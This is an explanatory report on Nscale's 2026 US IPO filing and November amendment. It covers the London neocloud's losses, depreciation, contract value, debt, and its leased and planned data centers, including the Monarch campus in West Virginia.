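# Nscale's 2026 IPO prospectus: losses, data center spending, debt and capital needs

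## What is Nscale, and what did it file?

Nscale is a London company that builds data centers and rents out their computing power, mainly to firms that develop or run artificial intelligence. On 18 September 2026, it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to sell shares to the public for the first time and list them on the New York Stock Exchange. According to the filing, the young company's revenue and losses were both rising fast. In the first half of 2026, it made a net loss of $1.02 billion on revenue of $140.6 million. On 12 November, Nscale amended the filing and added estimates through 30 September.

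### The business

Nscale rents out time on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations in parallel and that developers use to train and run AI models. Nscale uses Nvidia's GPUs. A customer could buy the same chips, but would then need a building, cooling, technicians and a large, steady supply of electricity, all of which Nscale provides. It also offers networking, storage, managed software and AI services, according to BusinessCloud. Companies like Nscale are known in the industry as neoclouds. Their main business is renting out AI chips, whereas general cloud providers such as Microsoft sell all kinds of computing. Neoclouds and general cloud providers also trade with each other, and Microsoft is one of Nscale's largest customers.

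Arkon Energy, an Australian company that ran infrastructure for cryptocurrency mining, spun out Nscale in May 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *AI infrastructure provider Nscale secures $1.1bn in series B funding*. Crypto miners run computers around the clock on calculations that earn new coins, so they need cheap power and buildings to house their machines, as AI computing does. One of Nscale's early sites, in Norway, draws on 30 megawatts of hydroelectric power, as SiliconANGLE's *Nscale inks 200,000-GPU data center contract with Microsoft* (2025) noted. The founder and chief executive, Josh Payne, once worked in coal mining, according to The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO*.

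*Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026) describes a May 2026 reorganization that put a new English holding company, Nscale Limited, above both Arkon Energy, the former parent, and Nscale Global Holdings, which had run the business until then. Some reports name Nscale Global Holdings as the company going public, but Nscale (2026) named Nscale Limited in its own announcement. Nscale Limited is to become a public company called Nscale plc before the shares start trading.

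In a March 2026 press release, Nscale (2026) called its infrastructure "vertically integrated", which means that one company owns several successive stages of production, in this case the power supply, the buildings, the chips and the software that runs on them. The case for owning them all is that power and data centers are scarce, and a company that controls its own power and land does not have to wait for a landlord to find them. EconoTimes' *Nscale Filing Puts $103.4 Billion in Active and Contracted TCV* (2026) reported that Nscale, in its September filing, named long construction times and access to reliable, large-scale power as the constraints on new AI infrastructure. For the software layer, Nscale agreed to buy Anyscale, whose product spreads AI work across many machines, for about $1.65 billion, according to The Next Web.

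Nscale plans to own more of its data centers, but for now it mostly leases them. Deutscher (2026), in *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal*, counted five facilities in operation, in Ireland, Norway and Portugal. Four of them are colocation sites, where a company installs its machines in a building it shares with others. At the end of August 2026, Nscale had 7 megawatts of active capacity in its own data centers and 48 megawatts in leased ones, according to ServerNews' *Британский необлачный провайдер Nscale подал заявку на IPO в США* (2026), a Russian-language article that draws on the Financial Times. Owning more data centers would require Nscale to spend far more money in advance, because an owner pays for most of a building before the first customer arrives, while a tenant pays month by month.

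### The September filing and the November amendment

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first register them with the SEC. For its first such sale, an initial public offering (IPO), it usually files a registration statement on Form S-1. Most of the statement is the prospectus, which describes the business, its risks and its finances for investors deciding whether to buy. Until the SEC declares the registration effective, the company may show investors the prospectus and ask how many shares they might want, but it cannot complete a sale. The preliminary prospectus used at this stage covers the business and the accounts but leaves open the terms that depend on investors' demand.

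Nscale reportedly hired Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan in February 2026 to prepare its IPO, according to Data Centre Review's *Nscale reportedly targeting $3bn US IPO*. On 17 February it submitted a confidential draft to the SEC, which allows this so that its staff can comment on a document before investors and competitors see it. Rijo, who took the dates from the SEC's public database, lists three amended drafts, in May, June and August, and the public Form S-1 on 18 September.

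The September filing left blank the number of shares on offer, the expected price range, the proceeds and the fees for the underwriters, the banks that sell the shares. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NSCALE files S-1 for NYSE listing, backed by 23 underwriters* (2026) forecast that day that the next amendment would set the valuation. The amendment of 12 November still gave neither a price range nor a share count, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Estimates Revenue at 14 Times Year-Earlier Level in IPO Filing* (2026). Without those numbers, readers cannot calculate from the documents how much Nscale would raise or what the company would be worth. The sums in the press, such as the $3 billion that Data Centre Review took from Bloomberg, come from reporters' sources.

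The figures in the two documents also differ in how thoroughly outsiders have checked them. In an audit, an independent accounting firm tests a company's books and gives an opinion. A review is lighter and consists mostly of questions and comparisons. KPMG audited Nscale's accounts for 2024 and 2025. Most companies must show three audited years, but Nscale qualifies as an "emerging growth company", a status in US securities law that lets newer and smaller companies show two. A third year would have added little about the AI business, since Arkon spun Nscale out in 2024.

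| Figures | Date or period | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual accounts | 2024 and 2025 | September filing | Audited |
| Half-year accounts | Six months to 30 June 2026 | September filing | Interim |
| Contract value, GPUs, capacity | 31 August 2026 | September filing | Nscale's own operating measures |
| Revenue, losses, cash, debt | Nine months to 30 September 2026, or on that day | November amendment | Preliminary, with no audit or review |
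| Contract value | 12 November 2026 | November amendment | Nscale's own operating measure |

The preliminary figures are the least certain, because Nscale published them before it had finished closing its books for the quarter. It warned that the final amounts could differ materially, EconoTimes reported. Subtracting half-year revenue of $140.6 million from the nine-month estimate of $307.5 million gives about $167 million for the third quarter, which is equally provisional.

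### Spending, depreciation and two kinds of loss

A company like Nscale can spend billions in a period and report a much smaller loss, or report a large loss from items that cost it no cash.

Suppose a company borrows $100 at 10% interest and repays the loan in one sum after five years. It spends the $100 on chips that last five years and rents them out for $30 a year. Power, space and staff cost $12 a year. There is no tax.

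| First year | Cash | Income statement |
|---|---|---|
| Loan received | +$100 | – |
| Chips | −$100 | −$20 |
| Rental income | +$30 | +$30 |
| Power, space and staff | −$12 | −$12 |
| Interest | −$10 | −$10 |
| Total | +$8 | −$12 |

The $100 for the chips is capital expenditure, money spent on long-lived assets. The company pays it up front, but accountants spread the cost over the years the chips are in use, here as a yearly charge of $20 called depreciation. (Amortization is the same treatment for assets without physical form, such as software licenses.) The operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running the business, including depreciation, exceed revenue. Here, $20 of depreciation and $12 of other operating costs exceed $30 of revenue by $2. The net loss also includes all other income and expenses, and $10 of interest brings it to $12.

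The depreciation is a real cost, even though the bank balance has gone up by $8. After five such years the company will have $40 in the bank, worn-out chips and a debt of $100. The $60 shortfall is the total of five annual losses of $12.

Some losses, though, involve no cash when the company records them. Suppose the lender holds a convertible loan note, which is debt that can turn into shares on agreed terms. If the company's shares rise in value, so does the lender's right to take shares instead of repayment, and accounting rules can require the company to record that increase as a loss. An increase of $15 would raise the net loss from $12 to $27 without changing the $2 operating loss or the bank balance.

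In its November amendment, Nscale reported a preliminary operating loss of $837.5 million and a preliminary net loss of $1.69 billion for the nine months to 30 September 2026. About half of the net loss came from financing items and tax rather than from running the business. Neither figure measures how much Nscale spent on chips and buildings.

In the summary table that Rijo reproduced from the September filing, "cost of revenue" excludes depreciation and amortization. A margin calculated from that line alone therefore leaves out the wear on the chips, which is among the main costs for a company that rents them out.

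### What counts as a contract

Nscale sells much of its capacity under take-or-pay contracts, in which customers pay for the capacity they reserve whether or not they use it. According to EconoTimes's summary of the September filing, Nscale argues that these contracts give customers a fixed price for years ahead and provide Nscale with predictable long-term cash flow. A company can also borrow against such cash flow.

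The promise protects Nscale if a customer loses interest in capacity that is already running, but it gives much less protection if Nscale is late. Nscale's largest customer by contract value is Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Under their agreements, payment depends on delivery and on the service being available, and in one of them the paid term for each batch of capacity starts only once Anthropic has accepted that batch, EconoTimes reported. Anthropic may also end part of its agreement if Nscale misses a stated delivery deadline, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale’s Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026). Nscale must therefore raise the money, buy the chips and get them working before the customer has to pay.

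Total contract value (TCV) is the sum that customers are due to pay over the full term of signed contracts. It is neither revenue earned nor cash received. In the invented case, a customer who signed for all the chips for five years would add $150 to TCV on the day of signing, even if the company owned no chips yet. The company would then earn $30 of revenue a year, starting when the chips went into service.

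The same arithmetic applies to Nscale's headline contract total, $103.4 billion at 31 August 2026. The contracts run for 5.7 years on average, or about $18 billion a year, according to documents seen by The Information and described in The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO*. The annual figure is an illustration rather than a forecast, because the contracts do not all start together. The total also appears to include the largest contracts at their maximum values. Microsoft could pay up to about $43.8 billion and Anthropic up to about $44.6 billion, which together make up 85% of the total, the same share that EconoTimes gives for the two customers.

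Nscale divides its business into "active" capacity, which is already in service, and "contracted" capacity, which customers have signed for but Nscale has not yet delivered. The headline figure includes both, but only $2.6 billion of it, or 2.5%, was active at the end of August. About 5% of the GPUs were active and, if the megawatt figures from ServerNews are right, so was about 4% of the 1.37 gigawatts of capacity.

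Reports disagree on whether Nscale's 461,000 "active and contracted" GPUs include the 25,000 it had deployed. Deutscher described the 461,000 as "another" group of GPUs, while EconoTimes counted the 25,000 among them. EconoTimes's reading is more likely, since a total labeled "active and contracted" should already include the active chips.

Dina (2026) reported in *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* that the active part had grown to about $6.4 billion, out of a total of $105.8 billion, by the amendment of 12 November. In about ten weeks, the active part had more than doubled, while the total had risen by about 2%. The total rises when Nscale signs more business, but Nscale earns revenue only from capacity in service, which the active part tracks.

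## Why did Nscale lose $1.02 billion on $140.6 million of revenue?

In the first half of 2026, Nscale spent $49 million more on serving its customers than they paid, even before depreciation of its chips. That shortfall was about 5% of the net loss. The rest came from engineering, depreciation, overheads and items below the operating line, such as interest, tax and changes in the value of financial instruments. Nscale's later estimates imply that the items below the operating line cost it at least $183 million in the half-year, and interest on its debt can explain very little of that.

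### From revenue to net loss

Revenue and the first two cost lines below come from the September filing, as Rijo reproduced them. The 2025 net loss comes from 中新经纬's *AI云服务商Nscale递交美股上市申请，上半年净亏损10.2亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report based on CNBC's coverage of the filing. The other lines are calculated by subtraction.

| Six months to 30 June, in $ millions | 2026 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 140.6 | 10.4 |
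| Cost of revenue, before depreciation and amortization | −189.6 | −7.8 |
| Left after direct costs | −49.0 | +2.6 |
| Product and technology | −51.3 | −7.9 |
| Left after both | −100.3 | −5.3 |
| All other costs and items | −919.8 | −363.6 |
| Net loss | −1,020.1 | −368.9 |

Cost of revenue is the direct cost of serving customers. For a neocloud, this is mostly electricity, rented space, network connections and the technicians who keep the machines running. Nscale's revenue rose to 13.5 times its level a year earlier, but its cost of revenue rose to 24 times its earlier level.

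Nscale's direct costs began to exceed its revenue in the second half of 2025. In 2024, when the company was much smaller, it spent 67 cents on direct costs for every dollar of revenue. From July to December 2025, it spent $1.67 per dollar, with direct costs of $37.8 million and revenue of $22.6 million (calculated by subtracting the first half from the full-year figures in Rijo's table). The ratio fell to $1.35 in the first half of 2026, but the gap in dollars widened because the business had grown so much.

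Product and technology spending usually covers the cost of the engineers who design a company's systems and write its software. Nscale spent $19.9 million on it in all of 2025 and more than two and a half times that in six months, but this spending accounts for only another 5% of the net loss.

The remaining $919.8 million, or 90% of the loss, includes depreciation and amortization, selling and administrative costs, and everything below operating income on the income statement. A year earlier, the remainder was almost 99% of the loss.

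### Where the new revenue came from

EconoTimes reported that Nscale attributed much of its first-half growth to GPUs that went into service in Portugal and Norway during those six months. Deutscher placed some of the working sites in Ireland but probably meant Iceland. In February, Nscale (2026) announced a loan for GPU clusters in Norway, Portugal, Iceland and the UK, and did not mention Ireland.

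Quarterly revenue shows the effect of the new sites most clearly. Subtracting shorter reporting periods from longer ones gives revenue of about $11 million in the third quarter of 2025 and about $12 million in the fourth. Revenue averaged $70 million a quarter in the first half of 2026 and reached about $167 million in the third quarter. Growth this uneven is normal for a company that relies on a few large clusters, because thousands of chips can start generating revenue in the same month.

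Nscale also became less dependent on its largest customer, which accounted for 52% of revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 73% in 2025, according to EconoTimes. Revenue from other customers rose from about $9 million in all of 2025 to about $67 million in those six months.

### Why costs start before a site earns

Before a customer pays for a cluster, Nscale has to secure the space and power, then install, connect and test the machines, all while paying rent and wages.

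In December 2025, Nscale agreed to rent 40 megawatts of data center capacity in North Carolina from WhiteFiber for ten years, for about $865 million, according to a press release listed on Stock Analysis' *Nscale Stock* (2026) page. Spread evenly, that is about $7.2 million a month. If Nscale had the space for four months before its customer started paying, it would record about $29 million of rent and no revenue from it. A rent-free period at the start would not necessarily lower that expense, because accountants generally spread the total rent over the whole lease, starting when the tenant gets access.

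Nscale also pays staff to plan and build data centers years before some of them open. It had more than 1,000 full-time employees at the end of August, with five data centers in operation and 12 more under contract, 中新经纬 reported.

Signing more contracts does not close the gap by itself. In an August article, The Next Web counted nearly 289,000 active or contracted chips. By the end of that month the total had reached 461,000, but the number running was still about 25,000.

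The $189.6 million in direct costs is less of a problem if much of it went on sites that were not yet earning, because those sites should produce revenue once they open. If most of it went on sites already running at full capacity, the prices customers pay do not cover power, space and staff. Direct costs fell from $1.67 to $1.35 per dollar of revenue between two half-years, as expected if new sites were filling up. But cheaper electricity or better-priced contracts would have the same effect, and one improvement is weak evidence.

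### The cost of wearing out chips

Depreciation comes on top of the direct costs. It starts when a chip is ready for use, so chips still in a warehouse or on a building site add no depreciation to the loss yet. Sites that opened partway through the first half added less than six months of depreciation, so the charge would have been higher had their chips been running since January.

The depreciation charge depends on how long a company expects its chips to last, which accountants call their useful life. Todorova (2026), writing for Leverage Shares, which sells exchange-traded investment products, says that much of Nscale's financing is based on a useful life of five to six years. Nscale's accounts may use a different period from the one its lenders expect.

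To see the effect of the choice, suppose Nscale spent $1.4 billion, the amount of the loan it announced in February, on chips that would be worth nothing at the end of their lives.

| Assumed useful life | Depreciation per year | Depreciation per half-year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $350 million | $175 million |
| 5 years | $280 million | $140 million |
| 6 years | $233 million | $117 million |

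If these chips were depreciated over five years, half a year's depreciation would roughly equal Nscale's first-half revenue. Depreciating them over six years instead of four would cut the reported loss by $117 million a year, without changing what the chips cost or what customers pay for them.

Depreciating chips over a long life postpones the cost, but the company bears the risk that they lose value sooner. Todorova points out that newer and more powerful chips arrive regularly, so older ones could lose value faster than lenders assumed. If customers stopped paying enough for Nscale's older chips, it might have to write down their value all at once, which would add to the operating loss in that period. Long take-or-pay contracts give some protection until they expire, because the customer has agreed to keep paying for the old chips after better ones come out.

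### The operating loss and what lies below it

The November amendment separates the cost of running the business from the rest of the loss. EconoTimes gives these preliminary totals for the nine months to 30 September, with the 2025 figures for comparison. The third line is again calculated by subtraction.

| Nine months to 30 September, in $ millions | 2026 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 307.5 | 21.3 |
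| Operating loss | −837.5 | −67.6 |
| Items below the operating line | −854.4 | −365.7 |
| Net loss | −1,691.9 | −433.3 |

Items below the operating line accounted for 84% of the nine-month loss in 2025 and about half in 2026. The net loss grew by $1.26 billion, of which $770 million came from the operating loss. The losses are therefore more than an accounting effect. Most of the increase came from the much higher running costs of a bigger business, even though the operating loss grew slightly more slowly than revenue.

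Depreciation on the chips probably does not account for all of those higher costs. Nscale had an operating loss of $837.5 million on revenue of $307.5 million over the nine months, so its operating costs were $1,145 million. If the cost of revenue and product and technology costs grew in step with revenue in the third quarter, they made up about $527 million of that total, leaving $618 million for everything else. Even if the 25,000 chips in use cost $2.8 billion, a deliberately high $112,000 each, and were all depreciated over five years starting in January, nine months of depreciation would be $420 million. That would leave nearly $200 million for administration, selling and other operating costs, including depreciation on buildings and power equipment.

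Some of those other costs may not have required cash either. For example, a company that pays staff partly in shares counts the value of those shares as an operating cost.

EconoTimes gives an operating loss of $837.5 million for the nine months but no figure for the first half alone. Unless Nscale made an operating profit in the third quarter, its first-half operating loss was no more than $837.5 million, so at least $182.6 million of the $1,020.1 million first-half net loss came from items below the operating line. Those items cost a net $854.4 million over the nine months. Unless they produced a net gain in the third quarter, the first-half operating loss was at least $165.7 million. The range is wide, but on these assumptions both parts contributed significantly to the net loss.

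Interest is unlikely to explain the $183 million below the line, because Nscale did most of its heavy borrowing too late to matter for the first half. Dina reported total debt of $78.9 million at the end of 2025 and, citing Bloomberg, $137.4 million at the end of June. Even at 20% a year, interest on the June balance would have been less than $14 million over six months. Nscale could have paid more if it borrowed and repaid a large sum in between, or if it paid interest on leases that do not count as debt. It also has a financing arrangement with Dell, which makes AI servers, and 中新经纬 lists that separately from debt. But such charges would have to be very large to reach $183 million.

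Tax is unlikely to explain losses this large, although a subsidiary can owe tax in one country while the group loses money overall. Exchange rates can also cause gains or losses, for instance when a company that reports in dollars owes money in kroner.

Accounting for a joint venture may also explain part of the loss. Until March 2026, Nscale was developing its Norwegian business partly through a joint venture with Aker, a Norwegian investment company. That month, Nscale announced that the venture's projects would become part of Nscale itself. A company that shares control of a venture usually records its share of the venture's profit or loss on a single line. Once it takes over the projects, it normally includes their revenue and costs line by line in its own accounts, which increases both totals. It may also have to revalue the stake it already held, which can cause a one-off gain or loss.

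### How a higher valuation can cause a loss

The March 2026 fundraising valued Nscale at $14.6 billion, up from a reported $3.1 billion or so the previous September. A rise like this can increase a company's reported loss if the company has already promised shares on older terms.

Suppose an investor pays a company $100 now for shares to be issued at the next fundraising, priced at $10 each or the new share price, whichever is lower. If new investors then pay $25 a share, the first investor gets ten shares worth $250. If accounting rules treat the promise of shares as a liability at fair value, meaning what it would be worth in a sale today, the company must record a $150 loss, even though it pays out no money. Once the company issues the shares, the liability disappears and causes no further losses, but the $150 loss stays in that year's accounts.

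The loss does reflect a real cost, but the existing shareholders bear it. They gave up shares worth $250 for $100, so they own less of the company than if the investor had paid full price.

The size of the loss depends on the terms. Suppose the investor had a 20% discount on the new price instead of a $10 limit. It would pay $20 for each $25 share and get five shares, worth $125. The company's loss would be $25, no matter how high the new share price went.

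Nscale had such a promise outstanding when its valuation rose. Nscale (2025) announced in October 2025 that it had raised $433 million from Blue Owl, Dell, Nvidia, Nokia and others through a "Pre-Series C SAFE". Under a SAFE, or "simple agreement for future equity", investors pay at once and receive shares later. The Series C followed in March 2026. If the SAFE capped the price investors would pay for their shares and Nscale carried it at fair value, the jump in valuation would have produced a loss in the first half of 2026 or shortly before.

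The timing of the loss and the small share explained by ordinary interest are both consistent with the SAFE being a cause. But it is impossible to tell from these totals which item caused the loss, and the SAFE cannot explain all of Nscale's losses below the operating line. Nscale had a net loss of $368.9 million in the first half of 2025, but an operating loss of only $67.6 million in the first nine months of that year. Unless it made an operating profit in the third quarter, at least $301 million of the first-half loss arose below the operating line. The SAFE did not yet exist, so something else must have caused that loss, and it could have continued into 2026.

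The convertible loan notes that Nscale sold before its IPO came too late to affect its first-half results. Nscale (2026) announced the $3.36 billion financing on 25 September, so at most the notes could have affected the end of the third quarter. They could have a larger effect in the fourth quarter if Nscale carries them at fair value and that value changes before they convert into shares. A fall in their value would produce a gain, so a lower valuation of Nscale could improve its reported results.

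### The third quarter

Nscale had a net loss of about $672 million on revenue of about $167 million from July to September 2026, calculated by subtracting first-half figures from the nine-month estimates. That is about ten times its net loss in the same quarter of 2025, which was about $64 million by the same method.

Stock Analysis's summary of a CNBC report gives Nscale's nine-month revenue of $307.5 million and net loss of $1.69 billion as third-quarter results, which overstates both.

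Nscale's revenue in the quarter was 2.4 times its quarterly average for the first half, while its net loss was 1.3 times the average. It lost $4.03 for each dollar of revenue, down from $7.26 in the first half. That drop is consistent with sites filling up, but a change in non-operating items could also explain it. In dollars, the net loss still grew more than revenue, rising about $162 million above its first-half quarterly average while revenue rose $97 million.

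### What used cash, and what could shrink

Nscale pays most of its direct and engineering costs in cash. In the first half, these costs came to $240.9 million, about $100 million more than revenue, not counting administration and interest. The cash shortfall would be smaller if customers paid in advance and larger if they paid late. Depreciation and any fair-value losses required no further cash.

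Nscale expects its profit margins to improve, Deutscher reported. Direct costs are the most likely to shrink as a share of revenue, because a half-empty site needs security, cooling and a network connection just as a full one does, and rent does not depend on how many chips are generating revenue. Revenue is also likely to keep rising for a while without new contracts, since the value of Nscale's active contracts rose from $0.5 billion at the end of 2025 to $6.4 billion by 12 November, according to Dina.

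A rough calculation suggests that those direct costs would use up more than half of the revenue from each chip. If 25,000 chips produced all the third-quarter revenue, each earned about $26,700 at an annual rate, or $3 an hour. If each chip costs $56,000 to buy and install, or $1.4 billion for all 25,000, and lasts five years, depreciation would be $11,200 a year. First-half direct costs, also at an annual rate, were about $15,200 per chip. Together, depreciation and direct costs would use up $26,400 of the $26,700, leaving almost nothing for engineers, administration and interest.

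The estimate is too favorable if direct costs rose in the third quarter, as they probably did, but too unfavorable if much of the first-half spending went on sites that had not opened yet. On these assumptions, Nscale can make a profit only if its direct cost per chip falls substantially or customers pay more.

Nscale's total depreciation will rise as it puts more chips into service. The Wall Street Journal reported in November that Nscale had significantly raised its short-term spending forecasts, according to a summary on Stock Analysis. Each new cluster must earn enough to cover its own depreciation before it can help pay for the company's overheads.

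Interest will rise too, because Nscale's debt grew from $137.4 million at the end of June to $5.5 billion at the end of September. At an assumed rate of 10%, the September balance would cost about $138 million a quarter, not much less than Nscale's third-quarter revenue. The income statement may not show all of that at once, because companies generally add interest on construction borrowing to the cost of the asset and expense it later as depreciation. The convertible notes would stop accruing interest if they converted into shares at the IPO, but Nscale would still owe interest on its loans for chips and data centers, even if a site opened late.

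## What is Nscale buying, building and leasing?

Nscale is buying Nvidia chips, building its own data centers and renting space in other companies' buildings. At the end of August 2026, it had about 55 megawatts of capacity in service and had signed contracts to deliver roughly 1,315 more. Its largest project by far is Monarch, a campus in West Virginia with its own gas-fired power plant. The first phase of Monarch would cost about $70 billion, about 70% of it for servers.

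### What is running and what Nscale has promised

Data center companies state their size in megawatts because the electricity supply limits how many chips a building can run. EconoTimes took the total capacity and the contract values below from the September filing. The operating capacity comes from ServerNews, and the middle column is total capacity minus operating capacity.

| At 31 August 2026 | In service | Signed, not yet delivered | Total |
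|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 25,000 | 436,000 | 461,000 |
| Capacity | 55 MW | about 1,315 MW | about 1,370 MW |
| Contract value | $2.6 billion | $100.8 billion | $103.4 billion |
| Sites | 5 | 12 | 17 |

To fulfill all the contracts it has signed, Nscale would need 25 times its current power capacity but only 18 times as many chips. The chips in service account for about 2.2 kilowatts each, and those still to come will account for about 3 kilowatts each, because newer models draw more power. Nscale's growth therefore depends at least as much on getting electricity as on getting chips.

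Nscale has signed contracts worth $101 billion for 1.3 gigawatts of capacity it has not yet delivered, so those totals must include Anthropic's 460-megawatt share of Monarch. ServerNews instead attributes both totals to 11 other projects. If no other customer had a signed contract at Monarch in August, those 11 projects would have to supply about 855 megawatts.

The company-wide total of 1.37 gigawatts is also easy to confuse with the roughly 1.35 gigawatts planned for Monarch's first phase. Anthropic's August contract covers only about a third of that phase. Radar Digital's *Nscale and Anthropic negotiate new US$ 45 billion deal* (2026) reported in October that Nscale and Anthropic were discussing another 460 megawatts.

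Nscale's signed capacity grew very quickly in August. The Next Web put its capacity "today" at 831 megawatts that month, which must include both active and contracted capacity. By 31 August the total had risen by 539 megawatts without requiring a new building to open. Anthropic's contract accounts for 85% of the increase.

### The main sites

Nscale owns some of its buildings and rents others, but it generally owns the chips in both.

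| Site | Capacity | Status at end of August 2026 | Owner of the building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sines, Portugal | 33 MW, with 233 MW projected for 2027 | In service | Start Campus |
| Glomfjord, Norway | 30 MW | In service | Probably Nscale |
| Narvik, Norway | – | In development | Nscale, formerly with Aker |
| Loughton, England | 50 MW, later 90 MW | In development | Nscale |
| Ward County, Texas | 200 to 275 MW | In development | A landlord |
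| Madison, North Carolina | 40 MW | In development | Probably WhiteFiber |
| Monarch, West Virginia | About 1,350 MW in the first phase | Site preparation | Nscale |

Sines probably provides more than half of Nscale's running capacity. Epoch AI's *Start Campus Sines Data Campus* (2026) uses satellite images and company disclosures to estimate the site's capacity at 33 megawatts in July. Start Campus owns the site, Nscale owns the chips and Microsoft uses them. Epoch AI estimates that the existing installation cost $1.3 billion and projects that the total will reach $8.8 billion by the third quarter of 2027, so the expansion would cost another $7.5 billion in about a year. Start Campus would presumably pay for part of that, since it provides the buildings.

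Reports differ on how many of the five operating sites Nscale owns. ServerNews says it owns all five and leases additional capacity, while Deutscher counts four of the five as shared colocation sites. One owned site with 7 megawatts and four rented sites with 48 megawatts in total would fit both the capacity figures and Deutscher's count. Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding* lists the Glomfjord site at 30 megawatts. If Glomfjord is the owned site, Nscale was using less than a quarter of that capacity for active contracts.

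Nscale (2025) described Stargate Norway, in Narvik, as part of its joint venture with Aker. Aker agreed to contribute $285 million in cash and land in return for a 9.3% stake in Nscale, according to Bloomberg's *UK's Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025). Nscale took over the joint venture's projects in March 2026.

On 31 August, Nscale (2026) announced two loans for its sites in the southern United States. It can borrow as much as $1.85 billion for the Ward County site and $1.2 billion for the one in Madison. The company said the loans would mainly pay for GPUs and the networking, storage and cooling around them. Deutscher, however, wrote that Nscale would spend these sums to build a 200-megawatt data center in Ward County and upgrade the Madison site. Nscale gives a higher capacity for Ward County, about 275 megawatts.

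Madison appears to be the site that Nscale agreed to rent from WhiteFiber in December 2025, since both are 40-megawatt sites in North Carolina. Nscale also rents a site in Texas, probably in Ward County. ServerNews reported that Nvidia had guaranteed $860 million of Nscale's lease obligations there, which means Nvidia would have to pay the landlord if Nscale did not.

### Monarch

Monarch was planned before Nscale was founded. Fidelis New Energy, an energy developer, announced it in August 2023 as a one-gigawatt, hydrogen-powered campus with a potential investment of $5 billion, according to Cleanview. Fidelis relaunched it in January 2026 as a natural gas project under a new company, American Intelligence & Power Corporation (AIPCorp). In March, Nscale agreed to buy AIPCorp, including a site of up to 2,250 acres (Nscale, 2026).

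The campus would generate its own electricity, so Nscale would not have to wait for a utility to connect it to the grid. Marcellus Drilling News' *Mason County, WV Data Center* (2026) reported plans for three buildings and 984 gas and diesel engines. ServerNews put the gas plant's capacity at about 2 gigawatts. Losing one of hundreds of small engines would barely reduce the supply, but Nscale would have to buy, fuel and maintain them all. At a rented site, the landlord and the local utility usually handle most of this.

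Nscale lists a planned investment of more than $20 billion on one version of its Monarch web page, and more than $69 billion on another version that describes a first phase of almost the same size. The newsletter article *Microsoft's Monarch Option* helps explain the difference. It treats the $20 billion as the cost of the campus and power plant, and estimates that the servers would cost roughly another $50 billion at recent prices for Nvidia's NVL72 racks, which each hold 72 GPUs. The total is close to the $70 billion that ServerNews reported.

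| Monarch, first phase | Cost | Share | Cost per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus and power plant | $20 billion | 29% | $15 million |
| Servers | $50 billion | 71% | $37 million |
| Total | $70 billion | 100% | $52 million |

The $50 billion is an outside estimate, and a buyer of this size might get a discount. Still, Nscale's own two figures differ by $49 billion, which suggests the estimate is about right. In March, The Next Web (2026) reported a plan for about 430,000 GPUs at the site. At $50 billion, each GPU would cost about $116,000, including its share of the rack.

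The buildings and engines could last for decades, but lenders assume the chips will last five or six years. To keep renting out up-to-date chips at Monarch, Nscale would have to replace most of the $50 billion part while the $20 billion part was still in use. The $70 billion total does not include those replacements.

Monarch would also cost more per megawatt than Nscale's existing capacity. Epoch AI's estimate for Sines works out to about $39 million per megawatt, three quarters of the figure for Monarch. The Monarch figure includes a power plant and a newer generation of chips. At the Sines rate, building and equipping all 55 megawatts in service at the end of August would have cost about $2.2 billion, some of it paid by landlords. The first phase of Monarch would cost about 32 times as much.

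Nscale might not have to buy every server. In March, it signed a letter of intent with Microsoft for up to 1.35 gigawatts at Monarch, which usually does not oblige either party to go ahead (Nscale, 2026). According to The Next Web, the plan combined a contract for computing services with a long-term data center lease. If Microsoft leased a building and brought its own chips, Nscale would avoid the largest cost but earn only rent on that part of the campus. *Microsoft's Monarch Option* describes the more expensive arrangement, in which Nscale owns everything, including the GPUs.

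Nscale says the campus could eventually grow to more than 8 gigawatts. At the first phase's cost per megawatt, that would take more than $400 billion, so the 8-gigawatt figure is best read as describing the land and the potential power supply. Dina reported in November that the Anthropic project alone still needed at least $30 billion.

### From order to first payment

Nscale may not have ordered a "contracted" GPU from Nvidia yet, and it may not have a building to put it in.

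When Nscale places a firm order, it takes on a purchase commitment, which obliges it to pay when the supplier delivers. Companies generally do not record the unpaid part of an order as debt, because they have not received anything yet, but they list large commitments in the notes to their accounts. If a company pays a deposit, it has less cash but records an asset of the same value, so the deposit causes no loss at that point.

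Suppose a company orders $100 million of servers and pays a 20% deposit. It pays the other $80 million when the servers arrive six months later. Installation and testing take three months, and the customer pays its first bill a month after that. By then, the company has been without $20 million for ten months and $80 million for four. If the building is late, the servers sit in storage. If the chips have a useful life of five years, each three-month delay takes away about 5% of the time they could generate revenue.

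The cash flow statement shows what a company paid for property and equipment during a period, usually including deposits on equipment. That total can understate what the company acquired, because it leaves out land paid for with shares, as at Narvik, and machines delivered but not yet paid for. Capital expenditure for a half-year can also include deposits on chips that will not arrive until the next year, so dividing it by the number of chips installed in that half-year gives a misleading price per chip.

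Nscale's chip plans have changed as Nvidia has released new models. In March 2026, Computer Weekly reported that Nscale had contracted supply of 200,000 GB300 GPUs. In August, The Next Web counted nearly 289,000 active or contracted chips, of which 194,000 were of the newer Vera Rubin generation. That leaves fewer than 95,000 chips of all other types, well below the 200,000 GB300s reported in March, so Nscale may have switched some customers from GB300 to Vera Rubin chips. Deutscher's report that Ward County will have some Rubin machines is consistent with this. Switching gives the customer better chips, but it makes the opening date depend on Nvidia's production of a new product.

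Nvidia owns part of Nscale, but it doesn't have to supply Nscale first or charge it less, according to a passage from the November amendment that Dina quoted from Bloomberg. A chip shortage could delay Nscale's sites even if the buildings and funding were ready.

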